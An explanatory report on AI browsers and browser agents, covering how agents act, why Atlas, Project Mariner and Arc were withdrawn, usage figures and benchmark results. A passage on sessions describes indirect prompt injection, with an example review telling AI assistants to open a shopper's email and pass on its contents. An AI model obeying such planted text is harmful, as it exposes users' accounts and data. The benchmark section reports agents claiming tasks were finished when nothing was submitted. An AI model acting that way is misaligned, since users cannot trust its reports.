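# The withdrawal of AI browsers and the security case for and against agentic browsing

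## What an AI browser is and how an agent acts inside one

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can read the pages the user opens. Many of these assistants can also act on the pages. The user types a request, and the software clicks, scrolls, types and moves between sites until it finishes the task or gets stuck. An AI model that works this way is called a browser agent, and agentic browsing means using one in any product.

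Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser of this kind called Comet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its own browser, Atlas, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) on 21 October 2025, and later said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. Older browsers have gained similar abilities. According to Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, University of Washington researchers tested seven products: Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Google's Gemini, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Brave Leo AI, Firefox AI Mode, and Claude for Chrome, an extension from the AI company Anthropic.

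The line between browsers designed around AI and ordinary browsers with an added assistant has blurred, so what a product can do is a better guide than how its maker packages it. Some writers draw the line sharply. Shivam argues in *OpenAI is shutting down ChatGPT Atlas* that an added assistant can summarise a page or answer a question but lacks deep access to the browser's workings. However, Google's *The new era of browsing* introduced "auto browse", a feature of ordinary Chrome that fills in forms, collects tax documents and puts goods in a shopping cart.

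### Answering, remembering and acting

At launch, Atlas combined three functions that other products offer separately or together. The simplest was answering questions about the page on screen. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* described an "Ask ChatGPT" sidebar that did this without the user having to copy the page's text into another window. Users could turn this off for a given site with a switch in the address bar, and ChatGPT then received none of the page's content.

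The second function was memory. If the user switched on "browser memories", ChatGPT kept key details from pages the user visited and used them in later conversations. OpenAI's example was a request to find all the job postings the user had looked at the week before and summarise trends in that industry. Users could view or archive these memories, and deleting their browsing history also deleted the memories that came from it.

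In "agent mode", which OpenAI offered as a preview to paying subscribers, ChatGPT could act on web pages. A user planning a dinner party could give it a recipe and ask it to find a grocery store, add the ingredients to a cart and have them delivered to the house. OpenAI prevented the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reaching other programs on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as those of banks, the agent paused to make sure that the user was watching. OpenAI's demonstration also showed a "take control" button and a red "stop" button, according to Axios.

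All three functions pass page content to a model, which can misread it. A misreading in the sidebar produces a poor summary, but in agent mode it can lead the browser to place and pay for a wrong order.

### One cycle of a browser agent

A language model takes in text and images and returns text. It cannot click on anything by itself, so an agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that feeds it pages, carries out its actions and applies checks. Google describes the working cycle in its developer guide to Computer Use, a tool for building such agents. One of the guide's sample tasks is to find a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii, leaving on 30 June and returning on 6 July.

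The cycle begins when the harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current page. The model replies with a proposed action and a short note on its purpose. For the flight search, the action might be a click at position 450 across and 120 down, on a grid that divides any screen into 1,000 steps each way. The note might read "click the search box to type the destination". The reply may also include a safety decision, which allows the action, blocks it or requires the user's approval.

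The harness then converts the model's position to a pixel, which on a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high is 648 across and 108 down, and clicks there. It takes a new screenshot, sends it to the model and receives the next proposed action, such as typing "Hawaii". The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it. If an action needs approval, the harness pauses and shows a confirmation request, which the user can accept or refuse. Chrome's auto browse, for instance, is meant to pause before making a purchase or posting on social media.

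*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts agents by what the model receives. Some work from annotated screenshots, some from the Document Object Model (the browser's internal outline of a page's text, buttons and fields), and hybrids use both. The researchers ran seven agents through flight booking, shopping and a forum reply on a test site they had built. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes, although one took up to ten on the flight form. They often behaved unlike a person. Some pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The test site was tidier than much of the web, so the completion rate is weak evidence of how agents perform in ordinary use.

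A sample program in OpenAI's developer guide illustrates the text route with a form for making a visitor's badge. The harness gives the model the page's text and a list of two controls, a box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". The model specifies the control to use and any text to enter, without needing coordinates. The harness rejects any other control and any name except Mira. Code outside the model enforces such restrictions, so they still apply when the model makes a mistake.

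An agent can take only a few kinds of action. OpenAI lists clicking, double-clicking, scrolling, typing, pressing keys, dragging, moving the pointer, waiting and taking a screenshot. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, the company now recommends that the model instead write a small script for the harness to run. One script can combine several actions or repeat an action under some condition. The agent then goes through the cycle fewer times, but it does more between checks.

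### Sessions, the same-origin policy and prompt injection

Most useful tasks on the web involve an account. When someone signs in to webmail, the site stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser and then treats whoever uses that browser as the account holder. This logged-in session lets the person open the inbox the next day without typing a password. Notebookcheck points out that such a cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. An agent in the same browser can therefore use the open session to read the inbox and send mail without a password.

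Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading data that belongs to another. If a person has a recipe site open in one tab and a bank in another, the recipe site's code cannot read the bank balance. But the policy only governs the code that websites run. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that reads one tab and types into another can carry data between them.

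Indirect prompt injection, or prompt injection for short, means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to compare kettles, and one customer review contains a sentence telling AI assistants to open the shopper's email and pass on what they find. A person would ignore the sentence, but the agent receives it in the same stream as the rest of the page and may act on it. OpenAI writes in its developer guide, "Page content can influence the model."

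OpenAI had told Atlas users much the same in its launch-day announcement. It warned that malicious instructions in a web page or email could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user was logged in, or to take actions the user never intended. The company added that its safeguards would not stop every attack, and it suggested using the agent in logged-out mode to limit the exposure.

### Chromium, the shared base

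Every browser needs an engine, the software that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen and runs the small programs in it. Writing an engine takes a lot of work, so most companies take theirs from Chromium, the open-source project underneath Google's Chrome. Atlas used Chromium, and Edge and Brave use it too. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* notes that Comet also uses it.

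Browsers built on the same engine also share its flaws. In 2026 Google reported that attackers had an exploit for a serious weakness in V8, the part of Chromium that runs programs in web pages. Recast Software, a vendor of IT management tools, used the case to point out that a fault in Chromium affects Chrome, Edge and Brave alike. Google can fix Chromium and release a new Chrome, but every other company has to add the fix to its own browser and deliver it to users.

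That work takes time. Veiverys (2026), in *Impact of the new 2-week release schedule on downstream fork integration*, asked Chromium's developers how a faster release cycle would affect products built on Chromium. Another participant in the thread asked the developers to keep patching old versions for four extra weeks, because some makers release a week or two after Chromium does. Greenblatt (2026), replying to Veiverys, doubted that most companies that embed Chromium would adopt the two-week cycle. These practitioners were discussing Chromium-based products in general, and none gave a figure for how far Atlas or Comet lagged behind Chromium.

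Delays in delivering security fixes matter more when fixes come often. Security Magazine counted seven Chrome updates within six weeks in 2026, each fixing at least one critical flaw. An AI company with its own browser must keep up that pace for as long as people use the product. OpenAI acknowledged this duty in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, where it told users not to stay on a discontinued browser that might stop receiving security updates.

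### Four places an agent can run

The same cycle can run in a standalone AI browser, an extension or side panel of an existing browser, a browser inside a chat application, or a browser on the developer's servers. Where it runs determines which sessions the agent can use and which company must patch the browser engine.

| Where the agent runs | Examples | Logged-in sessions it can use | Who must patch the engine |
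|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone AI browser | Atlas, Comet | Those the user opens in that browser | The AI browser's developer |
| Extension or side panel | Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome | Those already open in the user's everyday browser | The everyday browser's developer, such as Google |
| Browser inside a chat application | ChatGPT desktop app, Claude Cowork | A separate set, which the user builds up or imports | The chat application's developer |
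| Browser on the developer's servers | ChatGPT's cloud browser | A separate set, kept on the remote computer | The company that runs the service |

The last column follows from who supplies each browser; the companies' help pages do not discuss engine patches place by place.

A standalone browser starts without the user's logged-in sessions, but its developer has a strong incentive to make switching easy. Atlas offered to import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history on first use. Someone who made it their main browser would soon be logged in to most of their accounts there, and the agent could access all of them unless the user chose logged-out mode.

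An extension adds an agent to the user's existing browser, so they don't have to switch to a new one. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that can click, type and fill in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a ChatGPT extension for Chrome that does the same. Claude's extension has broad permissions. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, one lets Claude read the text of web pages and another lets it press buttons, type and take screenshots. Google makes both the assistant and the browser, and with the user's consent, its auto browse feature can also use Google Password Manager to sign in to sites where the user wasn't signed in when the task began.

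Chat applications initially keep the agent's browser separate from the user's own. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that this browser does not use the person's Chrome profile, and directs users to the extension for tasks that need an existing sign-in. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* says users can copy logins across by importing cookies site by site, with banking, email and single sign-on sites left unticked. Anything the user signs in to there stays available to Claude in later sessions on that computer, so the separation decreases as the user signs in to more sites. Anthropic strongly advises against using either its extension or its built-in browser for financial accounts or medical information.

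The cloud browser separates the agent from the user's own machine more than other designs do. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that keeps working after the user closes the laptop. It uses none of the tabs, saved passwords or cookies on the user's device. When a site requires an account, the user enters the username and password in a secure form, and the model does not receive them. The session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so its cookie is stored on a machine that OpenAI runs. A website can refuse the remote browser even though the same page opens normally on the user's device.

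An attacker can reach far less through a cloud agent signed in to one shopping account than through an extension in a browser where the user is signed in to their email, bank and employer accounts. Both agents still have to read whatever the page contains, and OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that the safeguards on their separate browsers do not remove the risk of prompt injection.

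## The AI browsers that were withdrawn and the reasons given

Google closed Project Mariner on 4 May 2026, and OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August. The Browser Company, a New York software firm, will close Arc on 22 December. Of the three, only Atlas was a standalone AI browser built around an agent. Mariner was an extension that let a model operate Chrome. Arc is a browser known mainly for new ways of arranging tabs, and most of the AI features it will lose this autumn are in its mobile app. The reasons for closing one of these products may therefore not apply to another.

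### Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser for macOS on 21 October 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it a once-a-decade opportunity to rethink the browser, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI had also promised versions for Windows, iOS and Android, as one user complained on X, but never released them.

OpenAI announced the closure of Atlas on 9 July 2026, the day it launched its GPT-5.6 model and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as building spreadsheets and slide decks. Users had about 30 days to move to another browser. James Sun of OpenAI explained the decision on X, and BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) summarises his reasons. Sun said the team had found it much harder to persuade people to change browser than to build the same features for the browser they already used. He also said that developing a new browser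 did not draw on OpenAI's strengths in models and agents or suit its mission of making AI useful to everyone.

OpenAI moved Atlas's functions to the ChatGPT desktop app, a Chrome extension and a cloud browser on its own servers. Sun said the app would never reproduce every Atlas feature, because the team would concentrate on what its agents needed. OpenAI told people who had made Atlas their main browser to export their bookmarks by hand, and warned that browsing history would not move automatically and that signed-in sessions could not be imported into another browser.

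The same help page's warning about security updates is a reason for users to leave Atlas now that OpenAI has decided to stop maintaining it. The warning would apply to any abandoned browser, with or without an agent, and it does not explain why OpenAI made that decision.

Journalists disagreed about what the closure meant. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, placed it among the side projects that OpenAI was cutting to catch up with Anthropic. Several outlets recalled that Fidji Simo, then an OpenAI executive, had told employees in March to avoid "side quests". *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (Engadget, 2026) argues instead that the company had come to see the browser as one feature of a larger product. It notes that OpenAI had been working since at least March on a "super app" to combine ChatGPT, Atlas and the coding agent Codex.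 Engadget's reading is more convincing about agentic browsing, since a company that thought browsing a distraction is unlikely to have released a built-in browser, a cloud browser and a new version of its extension together. But the standalone product did end, and by Sun's own account too few people would switch to it.

### Project Mariner

*Project Mariner is dead, but Google's browser-controlling AI plans are not* (Thubron, 2026) dates Google's announcement of Mariner to December 2024, while the Indian Express (2026) says Google first announced it at its I/O developer conference in 2025, where chief executive Sundar Pichai featured it in his keynote. Mariner began as an extension for an experimental build of Chrome and could later handle ten tasks at once. Only subscribers to a $250-a-month plan could use it, so most people never had the chance to adopt or reject it.

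The first sign of trouble came in March 2026, when Wired reported that Google was moving staff off the project. The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI* reports that Google confirmed the changes and said other products would use the team's expertise. According to Thubron, Wired also reported that some of the staff were moving to a new web-browsing agent meant to compete with those of OpenAI and Perplexity. Google was therefore still investing in web agents two months before it closed Mariner.

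Google closed Mariner quietly. In a notice on Mariner's web page, it gave the date, said that the technology had moved to other Google products and directed users with complex tasks to Gemini Agent, a general assistant that carries out multi-step jobs. Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026) adds that some of the technology went into the Gemini API, which other developers use to build on Google's models. Thubron lists AI Mode as another destination. Meanwhile, ordinary Chrome had gained the auto browse feature described earlier.

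Google has said where Mariner's technology went, but the reasons given for its withdrawal come from journalists. Thubron describes Mariner's use of screenshots as slow, expensive and prone to mistakes. The Indian Express attributes the weak adoption of browser agents partly to the computing power needed to process so many images. It also points to competition from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that controls a computer through typed commands, which the newspaper considers a more reliable way to complete tasks. These are plausible explanations of the market, but none is based on usage or cost figures for Mariner.

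### Arc

The Browser Company made two decisions on Arc, about 17 months apart, and gave a different reason for each. In May 2025 it stopped adding features. Josh Miller, the chief executive, wrote that Arc was "too different, with too many new things to learn, for too little reward" (quoted in Android Authority's *Arc enters maintenance mode as The Browser Company shifts focus*). He also thought its features lacked cohesion. According to TechIssuesToday, he admitted that the company should have stopped a year sooner, when early data on growth and retention had already shown Arc's limits. The Browser Company's *Letter to Arc members 2025* (2025) describes the change as slower and more deliberate than it looked from outside.

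The Browser Company put its effort into Dia, a new browser centred on AI. Arc then received only security updates and bug fixes (Oberoi, *Pour one out for Arc*, 2026). Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Trello, bought The Browser Company for $610 million in September 2025, and both companies promised to keep maintaining Arc. They kept that promise for a little over a year, according to Clubic's *C’est officiel, Arc Browser a une date de fin et elle approche* (2026).

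The Browser Company announced the end of Arc on 22 October 2026. In *A farewell to Arc*, it gave as its reasons that "keeping a browser secure takes constant, dedicated work", that AI is adding to this work, and that its engineering and security teams will now concentrate on Dia. The notice does not specify how AI adds to the work. Attackers may be using AI to find flaws faster, or AI features inside a browser may give them more to attack. These two possibilities have different implications for Dia.

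The shutdown has three stages. Nobody could open a new Arc account after 22 October. From 23 November, users can no longer sign in to the mobile app, Arc Search, and it loses its AI features, including Browse for Me, which condenses several web pages into a single answer. On 22 December, Arc stops working on macOS and Windows, and the company deletes personal data from the accounts within 30 days. Users can move their passwords, history, extensions and tabs to Dia, which the company says is more stable, faster and more secure than Arc. Clubic notes that the company has published no results to support the speed and security claims.

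Some users had hoped The Browser Company would release Arc's code so volunteers could maintain it. Miller considered this in 2025 but decided against it for the time being, because Arc and Dia both use an internal development kit that he thought too valuable to publish. Atlassian now owns that kit.

### The AI browsers that remain

Perplexity still develops Comet. In October 2026 it updated the iPhone version for Apple's folding phone (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*). A month earlier, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) described a backlash among subscribers to the paid Pro plan after the company began requiring usage credits for browser control, the function that makes Comet an agent. Perplexity also faces a privacy suit from Comet users (CNA, *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users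 who shut off tracking feature*), which a later section discusses.

Dia runs on recent Macs and on Windows 11, according to Geo.tv's *Arc Browser is shutting down* (2026). Its assistant can work across several open tabs, summarise emails and videos, and prepare a morning briefing from the user's calendar and inbox, according to Engadget's *The Browser Company is officially killing Arc on December 22*. The browser is free, but unlimited use of the assistant costs $20 a month.

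Atlassian wants to sell Dia to employers as a browser for office workers. When it bought Dia's maker, The Browser Company, it said that fewer than 10% of organisations had adopted a secure browser. The Browser Company's *Dia is built for work* cites a SOC 2 Type II examination for 2025, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's security and confidentiality controls worked over a period of time. The examination can reassure a buyer about how the company handles data, but it doesn't measure how often a malicious page can mislead the assistant.

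Chrome and Edge users can try the built-in assistant without installing anything, so a new AI browser has to offer more than an assistant to persuade them to switch.

### How many people used these products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a browser agent inside ChatGPT, in July 2025, three months before Atlas. The Information, a technology news service, reported that about four million paying subscribers used it each week at its peak, around the time of launch, or about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly. The four million figure is the most widely repeated one about OpenAI's browser agents, and it came from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project.

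OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent, but it missed this goal, according to The Information. The 11% figure is compatible with this because it counts only paying users, while the goal, as reported, covered ChatGPT's weekly users generally. Within months, the number of weekly paying users fell below one million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which relays The Information's reporting. Many subscribers did not know what the tool was for or that it existed. The Decoder adds that speed, reliability and security problems contributed to the decline.

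Some fall was likely, because a launch attracts curious people who try a product once. But a fall of more than three quarters is still large, and these subscribers could use the agent without changing browsers. The figure was leaked, however, and OpenAI has not publicly audited it. It also describes a different product from Atlas.

Evidence on Atlas itself comes from HUMAN Security (2026), a company that identifies automated visitors on websites that use its platform. It publishes each product's share of agent traffic every month.

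| Count and month, 2026 | Comet | Atlas | Claude's Chrome extension | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security, April | 48.1% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| HUMAN Security, June | 47.6% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 7.0% |
| HUMAN Security, July | 47.1% | 15.5% | 24% | 6% |
| HUMAN Security, August | 40.7% | Closed on 9 August | 22% | 19.8% |

Atlas was in decline before OpenAI announced its closure. Its share fell by almost five percentage points between April and June, and Claude's extension overtook it. HUMAN Security found that traffic from Atlas also fell in absolute terms, by 9.2% between April and May, while traffic from Comet fell by 6.8%.

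The August figures suggest that some Atlas users stayed with OpenAI. Atlas and ChatGPT Agent together made up about 21.5% of agent traffic in July. In August, ChatGPT Agent made up 19.8% and Codex, which appeared in the count for the first time, made up 7.3%, for a total of about 27%. HUMAN Security suggests that the end of Atlas may explain the jump in ChatGPT Agent's share. The timing is consistent with this, but traffic shares cannot show whether the same people switched products.

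Such shares are also an imperfect measure of popularity because they count visits, so one person who runs an agent all day has more weight than many who use it once a week. The shares depend, too, on which websites use HUMAN's platform. In April, 98% of the agent traffic HUMAN observed went to media, shopping and travel sites, so an agent used mostly for email or office software would barely appear in these counts.

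Comet's lead also looks smaller when compared with other automated traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that agents carrying out browser-style tasks produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, after their traffic grew nearly eightyfold in a year. Most of the rest came from programs that collect pages for training models or answering questions. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* attributes about 0.4% of AI-driven traffic across 2025 to Comet. Comet could therefore account for almost half of the agent traffic on one company's platform and still have a small share of the browser market.

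### What company statements can establish

The announcements are good evidence of when a company will switch off a product and where it will move the features, because the company knows both and users can check them. They are weaker evidence of motives, because OpenAI and The Browser Company were writing to customers they wanted to keep. Both companies therefore had reason to stress what came next and to avoid describing a product as unpopular, unprofitable or unsafe.

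Sun conceded that people were reluctant to adopt OpenAI's browser, and Miller conceded that Arc asked too much of its users. These admissions deserve more trust because they were unflattering to the speakers' own companies. The Browser Company also tells Arc users that security requires a move to Dia. That may well be true, but the company would have a commercial reason to say it either way, because it sells Dia subscriptions.

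None of the three developers cited prompt injection as its reason for closing a product. This is weak evidence about whether the risk influenced them, because a company would have had little to gain from announcing that it was worried about prompt injection and no reason to mention it otherwise.

The following table separates the explanations that the developers gave from those that journalists supplied.

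| Explanation | Atlas | Project Mariner | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security risk from the agent | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Cost of maintaining a browser | Implied by Sun's remark about strengths | Not given | Given in 2026 |
| Difficulty of winning users | Given by Sun | Suggested by journalists | Given in 2025, for ending development |
| Slow or unreliable agents | Not given | Suggested by journalists | Not given |
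| Consolidation of products | Announced by OpenAI | Announced by Google | Announced by The Browser Company |

### Testing the five explanations

There is no good evidence that security concerns caused any of the three closures. If the developers had been worried about giving agents access to logged-in accounts, they should have reduced that access afterwards. OpenAI's cloud browser does so to some extent, since it starts with none of the user's sessions. But OpenAI also directs people to a Chrome extension that can use the sessions in their everyday browser, and it advertised account login as an improvement in the new desktop app. The Browser Company is closing its older browser and keeping the one centred on AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it feared prompt injection. Researchers did demonstrate attacks on Atlas and Comet, as a later section describes, and security concerns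 may have put some users off.

As a reason for withdrawal, the cost of maintenance fits Arc best. After development stopped, security updates and bug fixes were nearly all that Arc needed from the company, and closing it frees the people who did that work. The saving may be smaller than it would be for two unrelated browsers, because Arc and Dia share a development kit and are both built on Chromium.

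Maintenance is a less complete explanation for Atlas's withdrawal. OpenAI no longer has to support a full browser for everyday use, but its desktop app contains one that handles downloads, printing, passwords and multiple tabs, and that browser's engine also needs patches. Maintenance explains even less about Mariner's withdrawal, because Mariner was a Chrome extension and Google has to maintain Chrome whether or not an agent runs in it.

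Sun's point about winning users has some independent support. Claude's extension, which people add to their existing browser, gained traffic share through the spring while Atlas lost it. PPC Land also cites Comet's much larger share as a possible reason for OpenAI to abandon a separate application. But Comet is also a standalone browser, and it was still the largest source of agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed in August, so some people will evidently install a new browser for an agent. Atlas was available only on macOS, so its record also reflects OpenAI's failure to release it on the systems most people use.

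The need to switch browsers was not the only obstacle, since most ChatGPT Agent users stopped using it even though they had nothing new to install. People have little reason to return to an agent that takes longer than they would or needs watching throughout (the next section looks at how well agents complete tasks). Poor performance can therefore explain low demand for agentic browsing in general. It is less helpful in explaining why a company would close a browser and keep the agent, because an agent that is slow in its own browser will also be slow in a side panel.

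High running costs might give companies another reason to ration these tools. Mariner's $250 subscription and Perplexity's credit charges for browser control are consistent with high costs but don't prove them, since companies also charge more for features they expect customers to value.

Consolidation is the only explanation that matches what all three companies did. OpenAI moved Atlas's functions into ChatGPT, Google moved Mariner's into Gemini products, and The Browser Company copied Arc's best-liked features into Dia. Google and OpenAI also merged products that were not browsers. TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* reports that Google is winding down Jules in favour of its Antigravity platform. OpenAI had treated Operator, an earlier web agent, much as it treated Atlas, according to Forristal in *The AI graveyard*. Jules had no browser to maintain and did not require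 users to give up Chrome, so Google merges overlapping agents even when the particular problems of AI browsers do not apply.

OpenAI probably decided which product to fold into another based on usage. Codex had passed five million weekly users by the end of May 2026 and reached roughly eight million by mid-July, according to unaudited counts by OpenAI executives reported in The Next Web (2026). Codex kept its name and its own mode in the new desktop app, while Atlas, whose share of agent traffic was falling, lost its name and stopped being a separate product.

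Combining products did not necessarily please users. Forristal reports that people found the July redesign of ChatGPT cluttered, and that OpenAI soon restored the familiar interface. The company had its own good reasons to maintain fewer applications, so its decision to merge them does not prove that customers wanted the result.

Arc's history suggests how these reasons can combine. The Browser Company stopped developing Arc in 2025 because of weak growth, but it still spent time on security updates. That upkeep became a sufficient reason to close Arc only after the company had given up on expanding it. Atlas may have followed a similar course more quickly, with low uptake on one operating system making it hard to justify building and maintaining versions for three more. OpenAI's counts of Atlas users and of the engineers assigned to the browser would show how much each reason mattered.

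## What users gain: time, completed tasks and protection from scams

A browser agent can save people time, take over work they find tedious or difficult, and perhaps notice a fraudulent website they would have trusted. Subscriber and visit counts are weak evidence of these benefits. Records of what people ask agents to do and tests of how often the agents succeed are better evidence.

### What people ask an agent to do

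*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how people use an AI browser. Five of its six authors worked for Perplexity and the sixth for Harvard. It covers the use of Comet on desktop computers from its launch on 9 July 2025 until 22 October, with records of millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. To learn what people wanted from the agent, the researchers took a random sample of 100,000 people who had used it and classified all of their agent requests automatically. They counted a request only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar, which excluded ordinary questions and web searches.

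Productivity, which covers documents, email, account settings and similar chores, made up 36% of the requests. Learning and research accounted for 21%, media and entertainment for 16%, and shopping for 10%. The most common single task, at 9%, was help with course exercises. Searching for products accounted for about 6%, and buying them was not among the ten most common tasks. The grocery order that OpenAI used to advertise Atlas was therefore not typical of Comet users' requests. Some completed tasks are also not clear gains, since a student who has the browser do an exercise saves time but may not learn the material.

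About a third of the requests took place on Google's document editors, email services and LinkedIn. People normally sign in to all three, so much of Comet's usefulness depended on logged-in sessions. Someone who followed OpenAI's advice to run an agent logged out would lose many of these uses.

People who got Comet on its first day made up 4% of users but made 19% of agent requests, and on average each made nine times as many as someone who joined when the browser opened to everyone in October. That first group consisted of subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and selected people from a waiting list, so its habits may not predict those of the general public. The data also exclude business accounts, private browsing and users who had opted out of having their data kept for training, so the 30% of requests classed as professional probably understates use at work.

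Perplexity has an interest in showing that people use its agent for many things. This is a bigger problem for claims about benefit than for a breakdown of requests by topic, and the Comet study makes no claims about benefit. The study lists the agent's economic value among the things left to measure, and adds that a task people can easily do themselves may not be worth delegating.

### How often agents finish the task

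Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the results. Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard lists scores of 97% for an agent from the company Browser Use and 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 300 short tasks on live websites. Progress has been fast, since Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* results list several models from early 2025 at between 18% and 30% on the same benchmark.

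The top scores mostly come from the developers themselves, who did not all judge success the same way. OpenAI used a different judge from Browser Use and did not publish its raw data. The choice of judge matters because a screenshot can look like success when nothing has happened. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) re-tested five small models offline on an older benchmark, WebVoyager, and found scores 12.8 to 33.1 percentage points below those their developers had reported on the live web. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the offline test and the live sites, but some apparent successes had left a shopping cart empty or a booking unsubmitted, which would be failures in either setting.

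Agents do less well on longer tasks. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) based 90 of the 200 tasks in *Odysseys* on the browsing histories of people in the United States and Britain, wrote 30 themselves and used a language model to generate the other 80, which human reviewers then filtered. In one task, a Canadian living in the United States plans a trip to Japan, which involves passport renewal, visa rules, travel warnings and a comparison of insurance policies. For *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 77 requests, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. They accepted any answer that met the stated conditions and checked its claims against the web pages the agent cited. *ClawBench* (2026) tests everyday online tasks, including some that end with submitting a form.

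Of these newer benchmarks, only KNOWS tested both Atlas and Comet as finished products. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a set of 110 tasks in which the agent researches a subject on the live web and then produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office programs. A typical task is to make a lesson on the history of video games for 12-year-olds, with a source, a picture and a credit on each main slide. The researchers estimate that an average task would take a person more than two hours.

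| Benchmark | Tasks | Best share fully completed | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 short tasks on live sites | 97.0% | Browser Use's own agent |
| EverydayBench | 77 everyday requests | 54.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Odysseys | 200 long tasks, most across several sites | 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| ClawBench | Everyday online tasks | 33.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
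| KNOWS | 110 research and office tasks | 2.7% | Comet with Claude Opus 4.7 |

The ClawBench figure comes from Steel.dev. The rows cover different models and differ in strictness, so the table cannot show how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. A comparison within one benchmark is more informative. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) found that the developer's own agent completed 76.3% of tasks confined to one website but 35.4% of those that required carrying information between sites. Only 48 tasks were of the second kind, and the test used reproducible copies of websites rather than the live web, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance in sampling.

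On KNOWS's main measure, a task fails if any one of its checks fails, and tasks average about 25 checks. Comet completed 3 of the 110 tasks (2.7%) and Atlas none, although Comet passed 65% of the individual checks and Atlas 41%. The automatic scoring agreed with a human expert on 82 of 100 sampled checks. At that rate of agreement, one mistaken check could easily fail a good piece of work, so the 2.7% is probably too low. The share of checks passed, however, can overstate the quality of the work. One of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its checks but was too visually messy to use.

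The KNOWS results also suggest that an AI browser can improve the performance of the model inside it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 65% of the checks in Comet and 39% in an open-source harness. Gill and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Comet's better handling of complicated pages and pop-up advertisements. Atlas showed no such advantage. GPT-5.5 passed 47% in the open-source harness, slightly more than Atlas, though Atlas chose its own model for each task and may not have used GPT-5.5.

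EverydayBench tested newer models, but as command-line agents rather than inside an AI browser. Across all 23 systems, 32.3% of attempts met the standard. The strongest systems lost most of their points on research, often because their answers went further than the cited page supported. A user has to open the page and read it to find such an error. The researchers also repeated attempts that a crash or time limit had interrupted, which a customer would have counted as failures.

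Agents also struggle across a wide range of websites. *WebFovea* (2026) describes *WebRetriever* (2026) as a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 websites in many industries and languages. Human judges found that agents succeeded on average 21.1% of the time at basic navigation, and 11.8% when the agents also had to extract and combine information. These averages include weak agents as well as strong ones, so they are a poor guide to the best product a person could buy today. But they suggest that good results on a few hundred familiar tasks may not carry over to a regional insurer's website or a supplier's ordering system.

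Agents also don't reliably report whether they have completed a task, so a user who wants to be sure has to check. In *ClawBench*, the strongest model worked through one long task correctly but never made the final submission. Another agent said it had finished, although its request was malformed and the site had recorded nothing. A third met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and went to a different website. *WebPageBench* (2026) found the opposite mistake in some agents working from screenshots, which failed to report between one in nine and one in four of the tasks they had completed.

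*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, found no published benchmark results or third-party testing for Comet, so customers have little information from the seller to judge it by.

### How much time an agent saves

Agents are not always quick. In form-filling tests by Wang and colleagues, they typically took up to three minutes. The researchers had to leave out Google's Project Mariner, then in beta, because it could not complete the tasks, which lends some support to the journalists who called it unreliable. In *WebPageBench*, the fastest harness took between 132 and 158 seconds per task and was the most expensive to run. Neither study reports how long a person would take. Someone who knows an airline's website may well fill in its search form in less than two minutes, but an agent working in the background can still free that person to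 do something else.

*CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 198 tasks that span several websites, tested Comet and Dia as well as twelve computer science graduate students, who had up to an hour per task. It used the students' results to gauge how hard the tasks were and warns against comparing them directly with the agents' results.

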